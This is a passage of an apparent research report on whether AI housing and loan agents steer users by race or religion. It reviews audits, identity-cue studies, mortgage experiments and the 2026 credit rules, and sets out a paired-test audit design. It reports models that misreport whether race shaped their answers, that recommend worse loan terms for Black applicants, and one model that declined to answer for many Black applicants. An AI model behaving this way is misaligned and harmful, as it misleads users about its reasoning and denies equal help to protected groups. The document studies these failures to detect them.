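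Lo found no refusals and no recommendations replaced with a fair housing warning, but searched for them by keyword. The prompt also limited each explanation to fewer than 12 words, so the models had little room to tell one renter more than another. *Assessing Sources of Bias*, by Samad, Lam and colleagues, tested longer texts, with seven models writing descriptions of 800 properties. The tone stayed very positive whatever details the prompt included. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't rule out steering, because a broker can be cheerful with two families and mention the library to only one.

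The null result in Lo's study is less general than the number of comparisons suggests, because the listings came mostly from expensive parts of the city. A model can't steer anyone to Eastfield if hardly any of the listings are there. The recommended homes were in neighborhoods with a median household income of about $158,000, where 38% of residents were nonwhite. The median New York neighborhood has an income of about $82,000 and is 76% nonwhite.

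Only about a third of the renters said that location mattered most to them. Their requests come closest to the vague preferences in Chicago, and averaging over all 150 renters would dilute any effect limited to those requests. The study could also have missed small effects. Lo estimates that it would very likely have detected a difference of $350 a month in the rent gap, but not one of $50.

Finally, Lo compared each identity with the renter who gave no name and did not directly compare Black-sounding names with white-sounding ones. This may matter less if the newer models also treat an unnamed renter as white, because the comparison is then close to the one a paired test would make. It may also matter less because the figures for the two sets of names are nearly the same.

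### Why the results don't contradict each other

The three audits differ in several ways at once:

| | Liu and colleagues | Samad and colleagues | Lo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Open recommendation | Open recommendation | Fixed candidate list |
| Identity cue | Stated characteristics | Stated race | Name or voucher |
| Models | GPT-4 | Seven models, since replaced | Three newer models |
| Places | Ten cities | Four cities | New York |
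| Result | Steering by race | Steering in some models and cities | Almost no effect |

The fixed list may explain Lo's result. A model that only reorders 120 apartments can't leave out a whole side of the city before the renter sees anything. The rent, commute and bedroom limits also leave little to interpret, and the older models steered less when buyers gave a budget and a commute. Lo thinks steering may happen when a model chooses where to look rather than when it ranks what it has found. Developers would welcome that conclusion, because they could then search with ordinary code and let the model do the ranking.

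But the cue may be responsible instead. A first name under a long request is a weaker signal than the words "Black homebuyer", and a model may ignore it. The voucher is some evidence against this explanation, since the prompt stated it openly and it still had little effect, but a result for vouchers may not hold for race.

The newer models may also steer less, since companies have had time to train the behavior away, deliberately or not. We can't tell from the three audits, because Lo didn't give the newer models an open task and nobody gave the older models Lo's list.

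The choice of city probably also contributed. Even the older models were inconsistent in New York. With only race stated, only Llama, of the seven, significantly favored areas with more Black residents for Black buyers. GPT-4o didn't do so there at any level of detail. Applying Lo's method in Los Angeles or Chicago would be a harder test.

Lo proposes an experiment that would isolate the effect of the task. The same renters, with the same cues, would ask the same models for homes in three ways: from a fixed list, from a list the model retrieved itself, and with no list. If differences appeared only when the model chose the areas, the fixed list would have prevented them. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) contains a task that would fit between the last two conditions. It gives a model 20 neighborhoods from a city and asks it to recommend five to a Black or white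 user, then compares the opportunity scores. The model can't overlook a neighborhood it has been given, but it still has to judge which ones suit the user.

A real housing agent may do both tasks, because somebody or something has to compile the list of 120 apartments. If the agent compiles it by choosing which neighborhoods to search, it does the open task first and then chooses from the fixed list. Lo's result covers only the second step.

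### Products in use

None of these audits tested a product that home seekers use. Lo planned a small trial of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini but didn't run it, and no outside audit of a deployed housing agent appears to have been published by early December 2026. GAO (2025), the auditing agency of the U.S. Congress, warned that chatbots may break fair housing law by steering people toward certain listings, but it didn't measure whether they do.

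Inman's *Will chatbots make housing discrimination worse* (2023) describes an informal trial by a real estate professional named Frank. He asked ChatGPT to identify mostly Jewish and mostly Black neighborhoods and then to find homes in them, and it replied with links to Redfin listings. Zillow and Redfin had connected their data to ChatGPT that May, and according to Keenan, their plug-ins were soon withdrawn over gaps in fair housing compliance. The trial exposed a missing safeguard but didn't test for steering, because Frank asked for the neighborhoods by race.

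The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that Elizabeth Delmelle, a professor of city planning, asked ChatGPT whether Kensington, in Philadelphia, was a good place to raise small children. ChatGPT answered no for most of the area and also advised her to avoid parts of West Philadelphia, including part of Kingsessing. She then said she was asking for a friend's family, who were Black, and asked whether that changed the advice. This time ChatGPT praised Kingsessing's history as a majority-Black neighborhood and called Kensington a fine option too.

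The reversal is striking, but Delmelle's last question invited it. She also had only one conversation, and no white family to compare.

The companies are better placed to run such tests, and Zillow sends its ChatGPT app a standing set of fair housing queries. When a request breaks the rules, ChatGPT explains the problem and suggests another wording. This would probably catch Frank's request. It would help less with a Black family in Chicago that asks for good schools and a sense of community, because that request breaks no rules. Such questions are common. In early testing of its own AI mode, Zillow found that many users asked about affordability and neighborhoods.

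## Does it matter how the agent learns who the user is?

How the agent learns who the user is matters a good deal, and it may be one reason Samad and colleagues found steering while Lo found almost none. In experiments that compare identity cues directly, a stated race usually changes a model's answers more than a name does. Two cues for the same group can even shift the answers in opposite directions.

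### Five ways to signal the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) used the first four example lines in this table. The fifth is the line about the first nurse's choir.

| Identity cue | Example line | What else it may convey |
|---|---|---|
| Stated label | "User is a Black male" | Little |
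| Name in a stored profile | "User name is Tyrone" | Age, social class |
| Dialect | "I done had unexplained weight loss for two days" | Region, formality |
| Past conversations | "Is it possible to do an electric conversion on a 2011 Cadillac Escalade?" | Interests, writing style |
| Values or tastes | "Sings in the choir of an AME church" | Religion, a real hobby |

A label stating the user's race is the clearest signal but the least realistic, since few people mention their race when they ask for a two-bedroom home. The other cues are more natural, but each brings extra information that could change the agent's answer for reasons unrelated to race.

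### The same comparison in housing

*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these cues in requests for neighborhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Each invented user had just graduated, gave a budget and a means of transport, and asked for five neighborhoods. Some users added "Keep in mind that I am Black" (or white, Hispanic or Asian). Others mentioned a job, hobby or amenity stereotypically associated with their group, or used a few phrases of its dialect. Seven models each received 8,600 such requests.

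The table shows the average Black share of residents in the neighborhoods that the models recommended to Black users. It omits the seventh model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because the paper prints that model's university results where its neighborhood results should be.

| Model | No cue | Dialect | Job, hobby or amenity | Stated race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.1% | 13.2% | 18.7% | 36.6% |
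| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 12.5% | 19.7% | 34.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.4% | 9.4% | 16.6% | 20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.2% | 8.9% | 19.6% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8.9% | 10.4% | 20.6% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.3% | 11.7% | 30.8% | 44.6% |

Stating a race more than doubled the figure in every model. For white users, stating their race changed the white share by less than five points, which fits the earlier finding that models treat users who don't state a race much like white users. Dialect had little effect, but the researchers changed only a few phrases, so a user who writes entirely in dialect might get a different result.

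Kantharuban and colleagues regard some adjustment to a stated race as legitimate personalization, because a user who writes "keep in mind" presumably wants her race to affect the answer. Steering law gives a broker less freedom to make such adjustments, and a broker can't tell from that request whether she wants Black neighbors or is worried about hostile ones.

The results for jobs, hobbies and amenities are harder to interpret because some of these requests stated a wish about where to live. They contained the words "I really want to live near", followed by an amenity that the models had listed as typical of the group. The areas that satisfy such a wish may well have more Black residents. The published averages combine these requests with ones that only mention a hobby, so they can't show how much of the increase came from stereotyping.

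The researchers also asked each model whether the user's race had influenced its recommendations. When GPT-4o answered no, the areas it had suggested to Black users were still 15.9% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when it had no cue about race. For Gemini, the figures were 17.8% and 11.3%. When the cue was indirect, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time, so a user who suspects steering can't rely on asking the model.

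### Why one cue can't stand in for another

Tonneau and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 14.8 million prompts, but it tested health, salary and legal advice instead of housing. A user might ask whether to see a doctor about unexplained weight loss, what salary to request for a software job in Seattle, or whether an employer was breaking the law by not paying overtime. They chose questions whose right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or sex. Three models (Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2) had to reply with yes, no or a number.

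For each prompt, the researchers measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without any cue. They then correlated these shifts across prompts. When Black and white users had the same kind of cue, the correlation was about 0.98. When users of the same race had different kinds of cue, it was about 0.66. So a Black-sounding name and a white-sounding name changed the answers to mostly the same prompts in similar ways, while a Black-sounding name and Black dialect often did not. Dialect differed most from the other cues, with an average correlation of 0.49.

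A correlation ignores any constant difference, so 0.98 does not show that the models treated Black and white users equally. Suppose that on four salary questions, a Black-sounding name changes the recommended salary by +$1,000, −$2,000, $0 and +$3,000, and a white-sounding name changes it by +$2,000, −$1,000, +$1,000 and +$4,000. The correlation is 1, yet the user with the white-sounding name is advised to ask for $1,000 more every time.

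The lower figure has a similar limit, because a label and a name could affect different questions and still produce the same average gap between Black and white users.

Some of the 0.98 probably has nothing to do with identity, because every name prompt adds the same words about the user's memory, and a model may react to those words whatever the name is. Dialect can't contribute to the 0.98, because the study compares Black dialect with standard English and includes no white dialect.

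Tonneau and colleagues compared the average gaps in outcomes between Black and white users across cues. Outcomes were usually close to equal when the cue was a name or past conversations, but often differed when it was a label or dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, at least two cues produced gaps in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that didn't overlap. An auditor who used only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32.4% of the time. The majority isn't necessarily right, and some of the gaps are tiny, but a result from a single cue can't support a claim about how a model treats Black users in general.

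One reason is that models often fail to recognize a cue. When asked to guess the race of users with Black cues, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of those with a label, 8.6% to 35.6% of those with names (depending on the list the names came from), 9.7% of those with dialect, and below 2% of those with past conversations. Lo's null result for names may partly mean that the models didn't recognize them as racial cues. That result would still be good news for users whose name is all the agent has.

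A model can also respond to a cue without identifying the user's race from it. OLMo 2 never identified a user writing in Black dialect as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, with Black users' outcomes 4% and 8% higher on two topics and 8% lower on the third. It may have been reacting to the grammar itself. An agent that answers "unknown" when an auditor asks for the user's race could therefore still treat users differently.

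In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a parallel study of seven models and more than ten million answers. They compared names and labels, each in two positions, with conversations written by people and by a language model. The tasks ranged from medical questions to judging who was at fault in a personal dispute.

Their correlations between cues were much higher, from 0.91 to 0.96, but they correlated the answers themselves, while Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts that the cues caused. If most users should see a doctor about chest pain, a model will give that advice under almost any cue, and that agreement raises the correlation.

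The gaps between groups still depended heavily on the cue. Weeber and colleagues looked for differences by gender, race and age on eight tasks, making 24 comparisons. A name in the system prompt, where a developer's instructions usually go, produced a significant difference in one comparison. A label in the user's own message produced significant differences in 20 comparisons. Conversations written by real people, which the researchers consider the most realistic cue, produced them in nine, and another cue produced exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. On two tasks, labels reversed the pattern between Black and white users that conversations produced.

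Where a user's identity appears may matter because a model may treat a statement in the user's own message as a request to use it. If so, an audit that includes "I am Black" in every request could overestimate the effect of the same fact when it appears only in a stored profile.

### What stored profiles change

OpenAI tested the effect of names stored in ChatGPT's memory in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024). It gave its models the first messages of real conversations under different stored names, then used another language model to judge whether the difference between two replies reinforced a harmful stereotype. That model flagged harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs, and its ratings for race were generally lower still.

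The exceptions are more relevant to housing because they involve choosing places for someone. ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, and in the travel category, ratings for race were slightly higher than for gender. The method is also poorly suited to finding steering, because a list of pleasant homes in Eastfield contains no stereotype for a judge to notice. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that changing a name doesn't capture differences in what people write about or how they write.

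Fuller profiles can change how a model reasons about questions unrelated to the user. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models' emotional understanding with either a privileged or a disadvantaged version of a user's profile in memory. One question asks what Kevin most likely feels when he gets an unexpected promotion (the correct answer is joy). Kevin isn't the user, so the profile should make no difference.

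Adding a biography to the context significantly changed accuracy in 11 of the 15 models, usually lowering it. Six models were also significantly more accurate with privileged profiles than with disadvantaged ones, by 1.3 to 5.2 percentage points, while one small model showed the opposite pattern. Comparing the two profiles is more useful here because both add a biography and differ only in its content.

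*Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) separates what a user is from what a user wants. The study gave five recent models 100 everyday questions and counted how often an answer left out something the user needed to know, such as a carbon monoxide warning for someone setting up a generator. One version of the models' memory identified the user as someone who spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or was dyslexic. These identities had little effect. The largest increase in incomplete answers was eight percentage points, and most increases were indistinguishable from zero.

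A stored preference mattered much more. Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" raised the share of incomplete answers in every model, from 16% to 64% in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 14% in Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The equivalent for a housing agent would be leaving out the new library in Northgate because the user once asked for short answers.

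That suggests a remembered wish can have more influence than a remembered identity, but it doesn't show that race or religion would be harmless in a profile, since Cahyono tested neither. Models also readily turn remarks into lasting notes. When a user said in an unrelated chat that she got anxious and was hopeless with numbers and forms, the models recorded it in 78 to 100% of cases.

Cahyono also found that three irrelevant lines of memory raised Gemini's share of incomplete answers from 16% to 28%. An auditor who compares a full profile with an empty one could therefore mistake the effect of extra text for the effect of identity.

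### When the profile contains values

A value can affect a recommendation in three ways. The agent can follow a wish the user has expressed, infer a wish from one of her traits, or interpret the same wish differently for users from different groups. The table gives invented examples.

| Value | Following an expressed wish | Inferring a wish from a trait | Reading the same wish differently |
|---|---|---|---|
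| Religious observance | She asks to walk to a synagogue, and the agent searches nearby. | Her profile says she keeps kosher, and the agent searches near synagogues unasked. | Two users want "quiet weekends", and only the Jewish user gets an Orthodox neighborhood. |
| Family plans | She asks for a bedroom for a baby. | Her profile mentions fertility treatment, and the agent drops downtown apartments. | Two users want "room to grow", which becomes a school district for the woman and a home office for the man. |
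| Political outlook | She asks for a town where people share her politics. | Her profile says she campaigned for a candidate, and the agent picks towns that voted for him. | Two users want "like-minded neighbors", and the agent assumes different politics for each because of race. |
| Living near one's community | She asks to live near her cousins in Eastfield. | Her profile says she is Black, and the agent assumes she wants Eastfield. | Two users want "a sense of community", which becomes Eastfield for one and Northgate for the other. |

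Following a user's preferences is normally good service, but an agent that infers those preferences from the user's race or religion is doing what a steering broker does. Interpreting the same preference differently for users of different races or religions is harder to notice, because each user sees a reasonable answer to her own question.

A user's wish can be hard to tell from an inference once her words have been rewritten for a profile. A woman who once asked for a church near her hotel may later have a profile note saying she values living close to a church. A request made for someone else can cause the same problem. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well OpenAI models infer preferences from simulated conversations. Accuracy was 42.1% for users' own preferences, but only 17.5% when the models had to distinguish them from other people's.

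The same test offers some evidence of stereotyping. The models identified a preference correctly 48.9% of the time when it fitted a stereotype of the user and 33.0% of the time when it contradicted one. The conversation contained evidence of the preference in both cases, so the models seem to have relied partly on what people like the user usually want. But the users were synthetic, and none of this measured home recommendations.

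In housing, there is good evidence that models follow practical wishes. When Lo changed the sentence about what mattered most to a renter, the median recommended rent moved by $646 a month and the median commute by about 12 minutes, both in the direction requested. Researchers have tested the four values in the table much less.

**Religious observance.** It isn't clear whether any audit has tested even a stated religion in a housing request. Samad and colleagues report that the GPT-4 audit by Liu and colleagues covered all seven protected characteristics, but Lo's list of the traits that audit varied doesn't include religion. No published housing audit appears to have tested a religious wish, or a habit like singing in a choir, in a stored profile. Outside housing, Fang and colleagues found that religion in a profile could affect a model's performance, but not in a consistent direction. DeepSeek-R1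 did better on the emotion test with Christian users than with Muslim users, while a small Qwen model did much better with Muslim users.

**Family plans.** Liu and colleagues varied family status, and two models tested by Samad and colleagues interpreted the same request from Chicago families differently depending on the family's race. Both audits concern existing families. No audit seems to have tested the effect of a plan to have children, whether the user gives it as a reason for moving or the agent finds it in an old conversation.

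**Political outlook.** Federal housing law doesn't protect political views, but they can act as a proxy for race and religion. Kantharuban and colleagues found models inferring politics from race. When users stated their race, the models more often described recommended areas as politically progressive for Black users and moderate for white users, although the requests didn't mention politics. No housing audit appears to have included political outlook in user profiles, or to have given users of different races the same political preference.

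**Living near one's community.** This value has the most evidence. In the stated-race results of Kantharuban and colleagues, models shifted their recommendations toward areas with more of the user's own group, though the phrase "keep in mind" makes it hard to tell whether the models inferred a preference or followed a request. The Chicago families, who also asked for community, are a clearer case of the same wish being read in two ways, but those prompts stated the family's race. Nobody has yet tested whether a line about an AME choir, left in a profile from an earlier conversation, would make a model read "community" the same way.

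## Do loan recommendations diverge as well?

In a large experiment on mortgages, language models recommended fewer approvals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for white applicants with identical finances. But those models were acting as lenders, whereas a housing agent would advise a borrower. No published audit appears to have tested whether an agent with a stored profile gives different loan advice to users from different groups.

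Steering in credit means directing equally qualified borrowers to more expensive loans or different lenders, or discouraging them from applying, because of a protected characteristic. Suppose the two nurses have the same income, savings and debts, both have a credit score of 700, and each asks the assistant how to finance a $350,000 home. It tells the Lutheran singer that she should qualify for an ordinary mortgage and names three banks. It tells the AME singer about a lender that specializes in damaged credit and suggests that she save for another year. She may well see this as prudent advice, and no lender has turned her down.

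Loan advice is harder to trace than a lender's decision. Most mortgage lenders must report the applications they receive, including denials, to the federal government and tell applicants the outcome. A borrower who never applies leaves no such record. An AI adviser can also draw on anything in its context, including the choir line, whereas a model that decides applications works mainly from a form.

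### The rules on credit steering

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids creditors to discriminate against an applicant in "any aspect of a credit transaction". It now covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance. The Fair Housing Act also forbids discrimination in home loans and their terms, so a mortgage usually comes under both laws. Only the Fair Housing Act lists disability and familial status.

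Regulation B, which implements the credit law, adds a ban on discouraging people from applying. The Federal Reserve adopted the ban in 1975 to address discrimination that happens before people apply. For the purposes of the ban, a creditor includes anyone who regularly refers borrowers to lenders or offers to choose a lender for them, which might include the company behind a housing agent.

Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, has a separate steering rule that bars loan officers and mortgage brokers from directing a borrower to a loan because it pays them more, unless the loan is in the borrower's interest. They can protect themselves by showing the borrower options that include the lowest rate and the lowest fees the borrower qualifies for. If this rule applies to software, an assistant that sent every user to its owner's expensive mortgages could break it without treating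 anyone differently by race.

The best-known case of human loan steering ended in December 2011, when Countrywide Financial agreed to pay $335 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The Justice Department alleged that the company had charged more than 200,000 Black and Hispanic borrowers higher fees or rates than white borrowers with similar credit. It also alleged that more than 10,000 had received subprime loans, which have higher rates and are sold to people with weak credit, while similar white borrowers got prime loans. Loan officers and brokers had discretion over prices, and borrowers who saw only their own offers couldn't tell what others paid. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations.

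### What changed in 2026

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for Regulation B since 2011. In November 2025 it proposed narrowing the regulation, and on April 22, 2026 it adopted the proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21 and makes three changes.

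The change removes disparate impact claims. The CFPB argues that the Act contains no language about effects, unlike the laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed such claims. But a 1976 Senate report stated that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Supreme Court has never decided the question for credit. The change matters less for mortgages than for car loans or credit cards because housing law still allows disparate impact claims.

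The CFPB still forbids neutral criteria that serve as proxies, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favor or harm a group. A line about a choir that no developer meant to use doesn't fit that description well.

The rule also narrows the ban on discouragement, which a federal appeals court had upheld in 2024. The old version covered any statement that would discourage a reasonable person, on a prohibited basis, from applying. The new version covers a statement only if the creditor knows, or has reason to know, that it would make a reasonable person expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected characteristic. "You may want to save for another year" would probably be allowed, because it does not imply that race is the reason.

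Encouraging one group can also no longer count as discouraging people who "were not the intended recipients". If the assistant recommends a cheap loan to the Lutheran singer and never mentions it to the AME singer, the discouragement rule seems not to protect the AME singer. The Act's general ban on discrimination remains, but the CFPB notes that the regulation generally protects only people who have requested or received credit.

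The last change concerns special purpose credit programs, which lend to people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. NCLC, a consumer law group, concludes in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the new conditions practically end such programs at for-profit lenders. The ban doesn't cover nonprofit programs or programs authorized by federal or state law. An agent that names a different loan for a Black user might therefore be pointing her to a program created for Black borrowers, and an auditor would still have to rule that out.

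Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026) reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance, the nonprofit Rise Economy, a statistical analysis firm and a software company sued in Washington. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit on October 29. Neither case appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

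State rules are in dispute too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports that the association has asked a federal court to strike down the rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices.

### A thousand mortgage applications

The best evidence on language models and home loans comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024; last revised August 2025). The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022 and put the loan amount, property value, state, and applicant's income and debts into prompts. The public data leave out credit scores, so the researchers assigned scores of 640, 715 and 790. Each application appeared six times, once for each combination of credit score and race, with the applicant labeled Black or white.

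The model had to reply with two numbers. One was a 1 or 0 for whether to approve the loan, and the other was an interest rate between 3% and 10%, in steps of half a point. GPT-4 Turbo, the main model, answered all 6,000 prompts without any memory of the others. The researchers then estimated this equation for each of the two numbers:

recommendation = a × credit score + b × Black + application effect + error

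The application effect accounts for everything that stays the same across the six versions, such as income and property value, so b measures only the effect of changing the race line from white to Black. The table shows this effect for GPT-4 Turbo, along with the results of several variations.

| What the prompt contained | Difference in approval for Black applicants | Difference in interest rate |
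|---|---|---|
| Stated race, average credit score | −8.5 points | +0.35 points |
| Stated race, credit score of 654 | −13.3 points | +0.47 points |
| Name only | −1.3 points | +0.10 points |
| City only | Not significant | +0.06 points |
| Stated race and an instruction to "use no bias" | About zero | +0.14 points |

(All differences are in percentage points. The "city only" row compares the cities with the largest and smallest Black shares of residents in each state.)

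The gaps were largest for applicants with low credit scores, high debts or small down payments. On the average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would cost a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 about $99 more a month, or $35,700 over 30 years.

Bowen and colleagues also express the gaps in credit score points. A score 61 points higher raised the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points on average, so they equate the racial gap of 8.5 percentage points with a drop of about 120 points in a white applicant's score. This comparison doesn't quite work because the 4.3 is an average for both races, and credit scores affected the model's approval decisions much less for white applicants. In slides for a January 2026 conference, Bowen and colleagues put the effect for white applicants at only 1.9 percentage points. A 120-point drop would therefore lower a white applicant's approval rate by less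 than four percentage points, under half the racial gap. Their equivalent for interest rates, about 30 points of credit score, is more reliable because credit scores strongly affected the rates for all applicants.

Applicants labeled Hispanic also did worse, by roughly half as much as Black applicants. White and Asian applicants did slightly better than applicants whose prompts didn't mention race. Age made a modest difference, with 70-year-olds getting rates 0.17 points higher than 30-year-olds. Results for men and women did not differ significantly.

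### Other models, and one that wouldn't answer

The experiment covered eight models available in April 2024: Claude 3 Sonnet and Opus, two sizes of Llama 3, two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. All eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, and five also approved fewer of them. Of the other three, the smaller Llama approved every applicant, and GPT-4 and the larger Llama showed no significant gap in approvals.

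Bowen and colleagues suggest that the pattern may persist in future models, partly because Opus had a larger approval gap than the less advanced Sonnet. This comparison seems a weak basis for a forecast, since both models belong to the same generation. Newer models have replaced all eight, and Lo's null result for housing is a reason not to assume the new ones behave the same way.

Opus also gave a usable answer for nearly every white applicant but for only 74% of Black applicants, even though the researchers tried each prompt up to ten times. When it had room to explain, it often objected to the inclusion of race and suggested talking to a qualified loan officer. The objection is reasonable, but Opus hardly ever raised it when the applicant was white. An adviser that did this would send Black users away without help, and an auditor could easily miss it because an analysis limited to usable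 answers would leave those users out.

Names had 15 to 29% of the effect of a stated race, which fits the pattern in the studies of identity cues. The city result is harder to interpret because a city can matter to a lender for reasons other than its residents' race. In 12 states, the Black share of the population also differs by less than five percentage points between the cities where it is highest and lowest, so the average includes many pairs with almost no racial signal.

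Surprisingly, telling the model to "use no bias" removed the approval gap at every credit score and about 60% of the gap in interest rates. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws removed about 70% of the approval gap but only 30% of the rate gap. Developers could easily add such a line, but the researchers tested both instructions only on GPT-4 Turbo and only with race stated outright. It is uncertain whether an instruction would help when the cue is a choir or a name that the model doesn't treat as information about race.

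The researchers also tested whether race gave the model useful information about risk. They matched 1,000 approved loans to records of the borrowers' true credit scores and later payments. When the prompt left race out, GPT-4 Turbo's rates were 0.30 points higher for Black borrowers, but the difference fell to a statistically insignificant 0.06 points after controlling for credit score, debts and down payment. When the prompt stated the borrower's race, a gap of 0.43 points remained after the same adjustment.

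Bowen and colleagues conclude that these higher rates were probably not profitable, since Black borrowers fell behind on payments no more often than white ones. But the 95% confidence interval implied by their slides is too wide to support that conclusion, running from about 7 percentage points less delinquency among Black borrowers to 9 points more. A lender may not charge someone more because of her race even if doing so would be profitable.

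### From deciding to advising

Bowen and colleagues chose mortgage approval as a test because strict laws govern it and the models' training data include those laws. Bias here would therefore suggest a risk in other financial uses, such as customer service and financial advice. The researchers don't expect banks to approve mortgages with an off-the-shelf chatbot.

That inference is plausible but untested for housing agents. A model playing the lender has a reason to consider the risk of default, whereas an adviser is supposed to serve the borrower. An adviser might respond to the same cue by mentioning down payment assistance or warning her about predatory lenders. Either response could be useful, but it could also amount to assuming that she is poor.

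The closest evidence on financial advice comes from the salary questions in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, where racial gaps varied with the cue used to signal identity. But those questions involved no lender or loan product, and the users had no full profile like one a housing agent might keep.

An adviser may also know less about a borrower than a lender does. People rarely give a credit score when they ask what they can afford, so the agent has to guess, much as some brokers seem to guess a client's budget from her race. An auditor can test for this by running the same pair with and without a stated score. If the two nurses get the same advice when their scores are stated but different advice when they aren't, the agent is probably inferring creditworthiness from the line about the choir.

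### What a credit audit should record

Loan steering can happen in several parts of an answer, so an auditor needs to record more than the interest rate. The examples are invented.

| Outcome | What to record | How the nurses' answers might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Product named | Type and length of loan, fixed or adjustable rate | An ordinary mortgage for one, a subprime loan for the other |
| Rate or cost quoted | Rate, fees and total cost | 6.2% for one, 6.7% for the other |
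| Lenders suggested | Names, and what those lenders usually charge | Three banks, or one high-cost lender |
| Encouragement to apply | Whether the agent advises applying now or waiting, or declines to answer | "You're in good shape", or "build up your savings first" |
| Documents requested | Number and kind | Two pay stubs, or two years of tax returns and a letter about past debts |

An audit has to consider rates and fees together, since a loan with a lower rate can cost more once fees are included. Mortgage rates also change daily, so both members of a pair should ask at about the same time.

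Evidence on human lenders supports having audits record encouragement as carefully as price. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that minority borrowers had less access to loans than otherwise identical white borrowers, even with the same loan officer, while differences in cost were close to zero. With automated underwriting, the gaps in access were smaller but the gaps in cost were slightly larger. An audit of rates alone would have missed most of the problem with the human lenders.

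The two users also need the same credit score, income, debts and savings, because these differ by race in real data. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that minority applicants tend to have much lower scores and to borrow more relative to what they own. Such differences explained most of the racial gap in denials. One or two percentage points remained, some of which came from risks the researchers couldn't observe directly. An auditor who compared the advice given to real Black and white users without accounting for their finances could mistake ordinary underwriting for steering.

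An audit that holds finances fixed can miss unfair outcomes, because a borrower's finances can reflect earlier discrimination. Rouzer notes that the gap in homeownership between Black and white Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. Parents who own a home can often help with a down payment, and a larger down payment usually means a cheaper loan. Suppose a broker steered the AME singer's parents into a subprime loan in 2006 and they lost their house. Her own credit record may be spotless, but she has less to put down than a colleague whose parents kept their home. If an agent quotes each woman the going rate for her down payment, the AME singer will pay more, but the agent isn't steering either of them and a paired audit would correctly clear it.

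## How should an audit of a housing agent be designed?

An auditor can run paired tests on a housing agent much as HUD ran them on brokers. But the brokers didn't know the testers, while a housing agent may have months of notes on its user. The auditor has to create such notes for both testers in a pair without introducing any differences besides the trait being tested.

A paired test of this kind can show whether the agent treats matched users differently, but not whether real users from different groups end up in different places, because real users aren't matched. Measuring that requires a second audit with a different design.

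### The paired test, step by step

The two nurses from the earlier example, one in an AME choir and one in a Lutheran choir, can serve as the testers.

1. Write the scenarios. Each one fixes a city, a budget, the user's needs and the exact wording of the request. It also needs a stock reply, such as "I'm open to anywhere that fits", in case the agent answers with a question. Before sending anything, the auditor should check that each scenario leaves room for steering. Lo made a similar check and would have rewritten the budgets if the typical renter had fewer than ten suitable listings. The typical renter had 511. But the median listing in Lo's data cost more than about 87% of recent unsubsidized rentals in New York, so plenty of homes didn't mean plenty of different neighborhoods. A steering audit should confirm that suitable homes exist in both Eastfield and Northgate.

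2. Create matched profiles. Both nurses get the same job, child and dog, and the same number of notes of about the same length. The Lutheran choir is there for this reason. If only one nurse sang, the auditor would be testing the effect of singing as well. Names need the same care. In Lo's lists, 11 of the 18 white-sounding names ranked in the top quarter for mothers' education, and none of the Black-sounding names did. That imbalance should have widened any gap, so it doesn't undermine Lo's null result, but an auditor who did find a gap with those names couldn't tell race from class.

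3. Seed the stored profile through earlier sessions. Tonneau and colleagues simply placed a line marked as memory in front of each question. That is quick and exact, but it skips the stage at which a product decides what to keep. To include that stage, each nurse should hold several ordinary conversations, about night shifts, a sick dog and a choir rehearsal, some days before she asks for a home. The two sets of messages should match word for word except for the cue. The auditor then waits for the product to update the profile and copies whatever it will show.

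4. Start clean accounts. All of them should have the same subscription, settings, language and approximate location, with no connected apps. An account is no longer clean after one housing request, because the request itself enters the history. The next run would come from a nurse who has already looked at homes in Eastfield. With a product that remembers, a true replicate therefore needs a fresh account or a reliable way to restore the old one.

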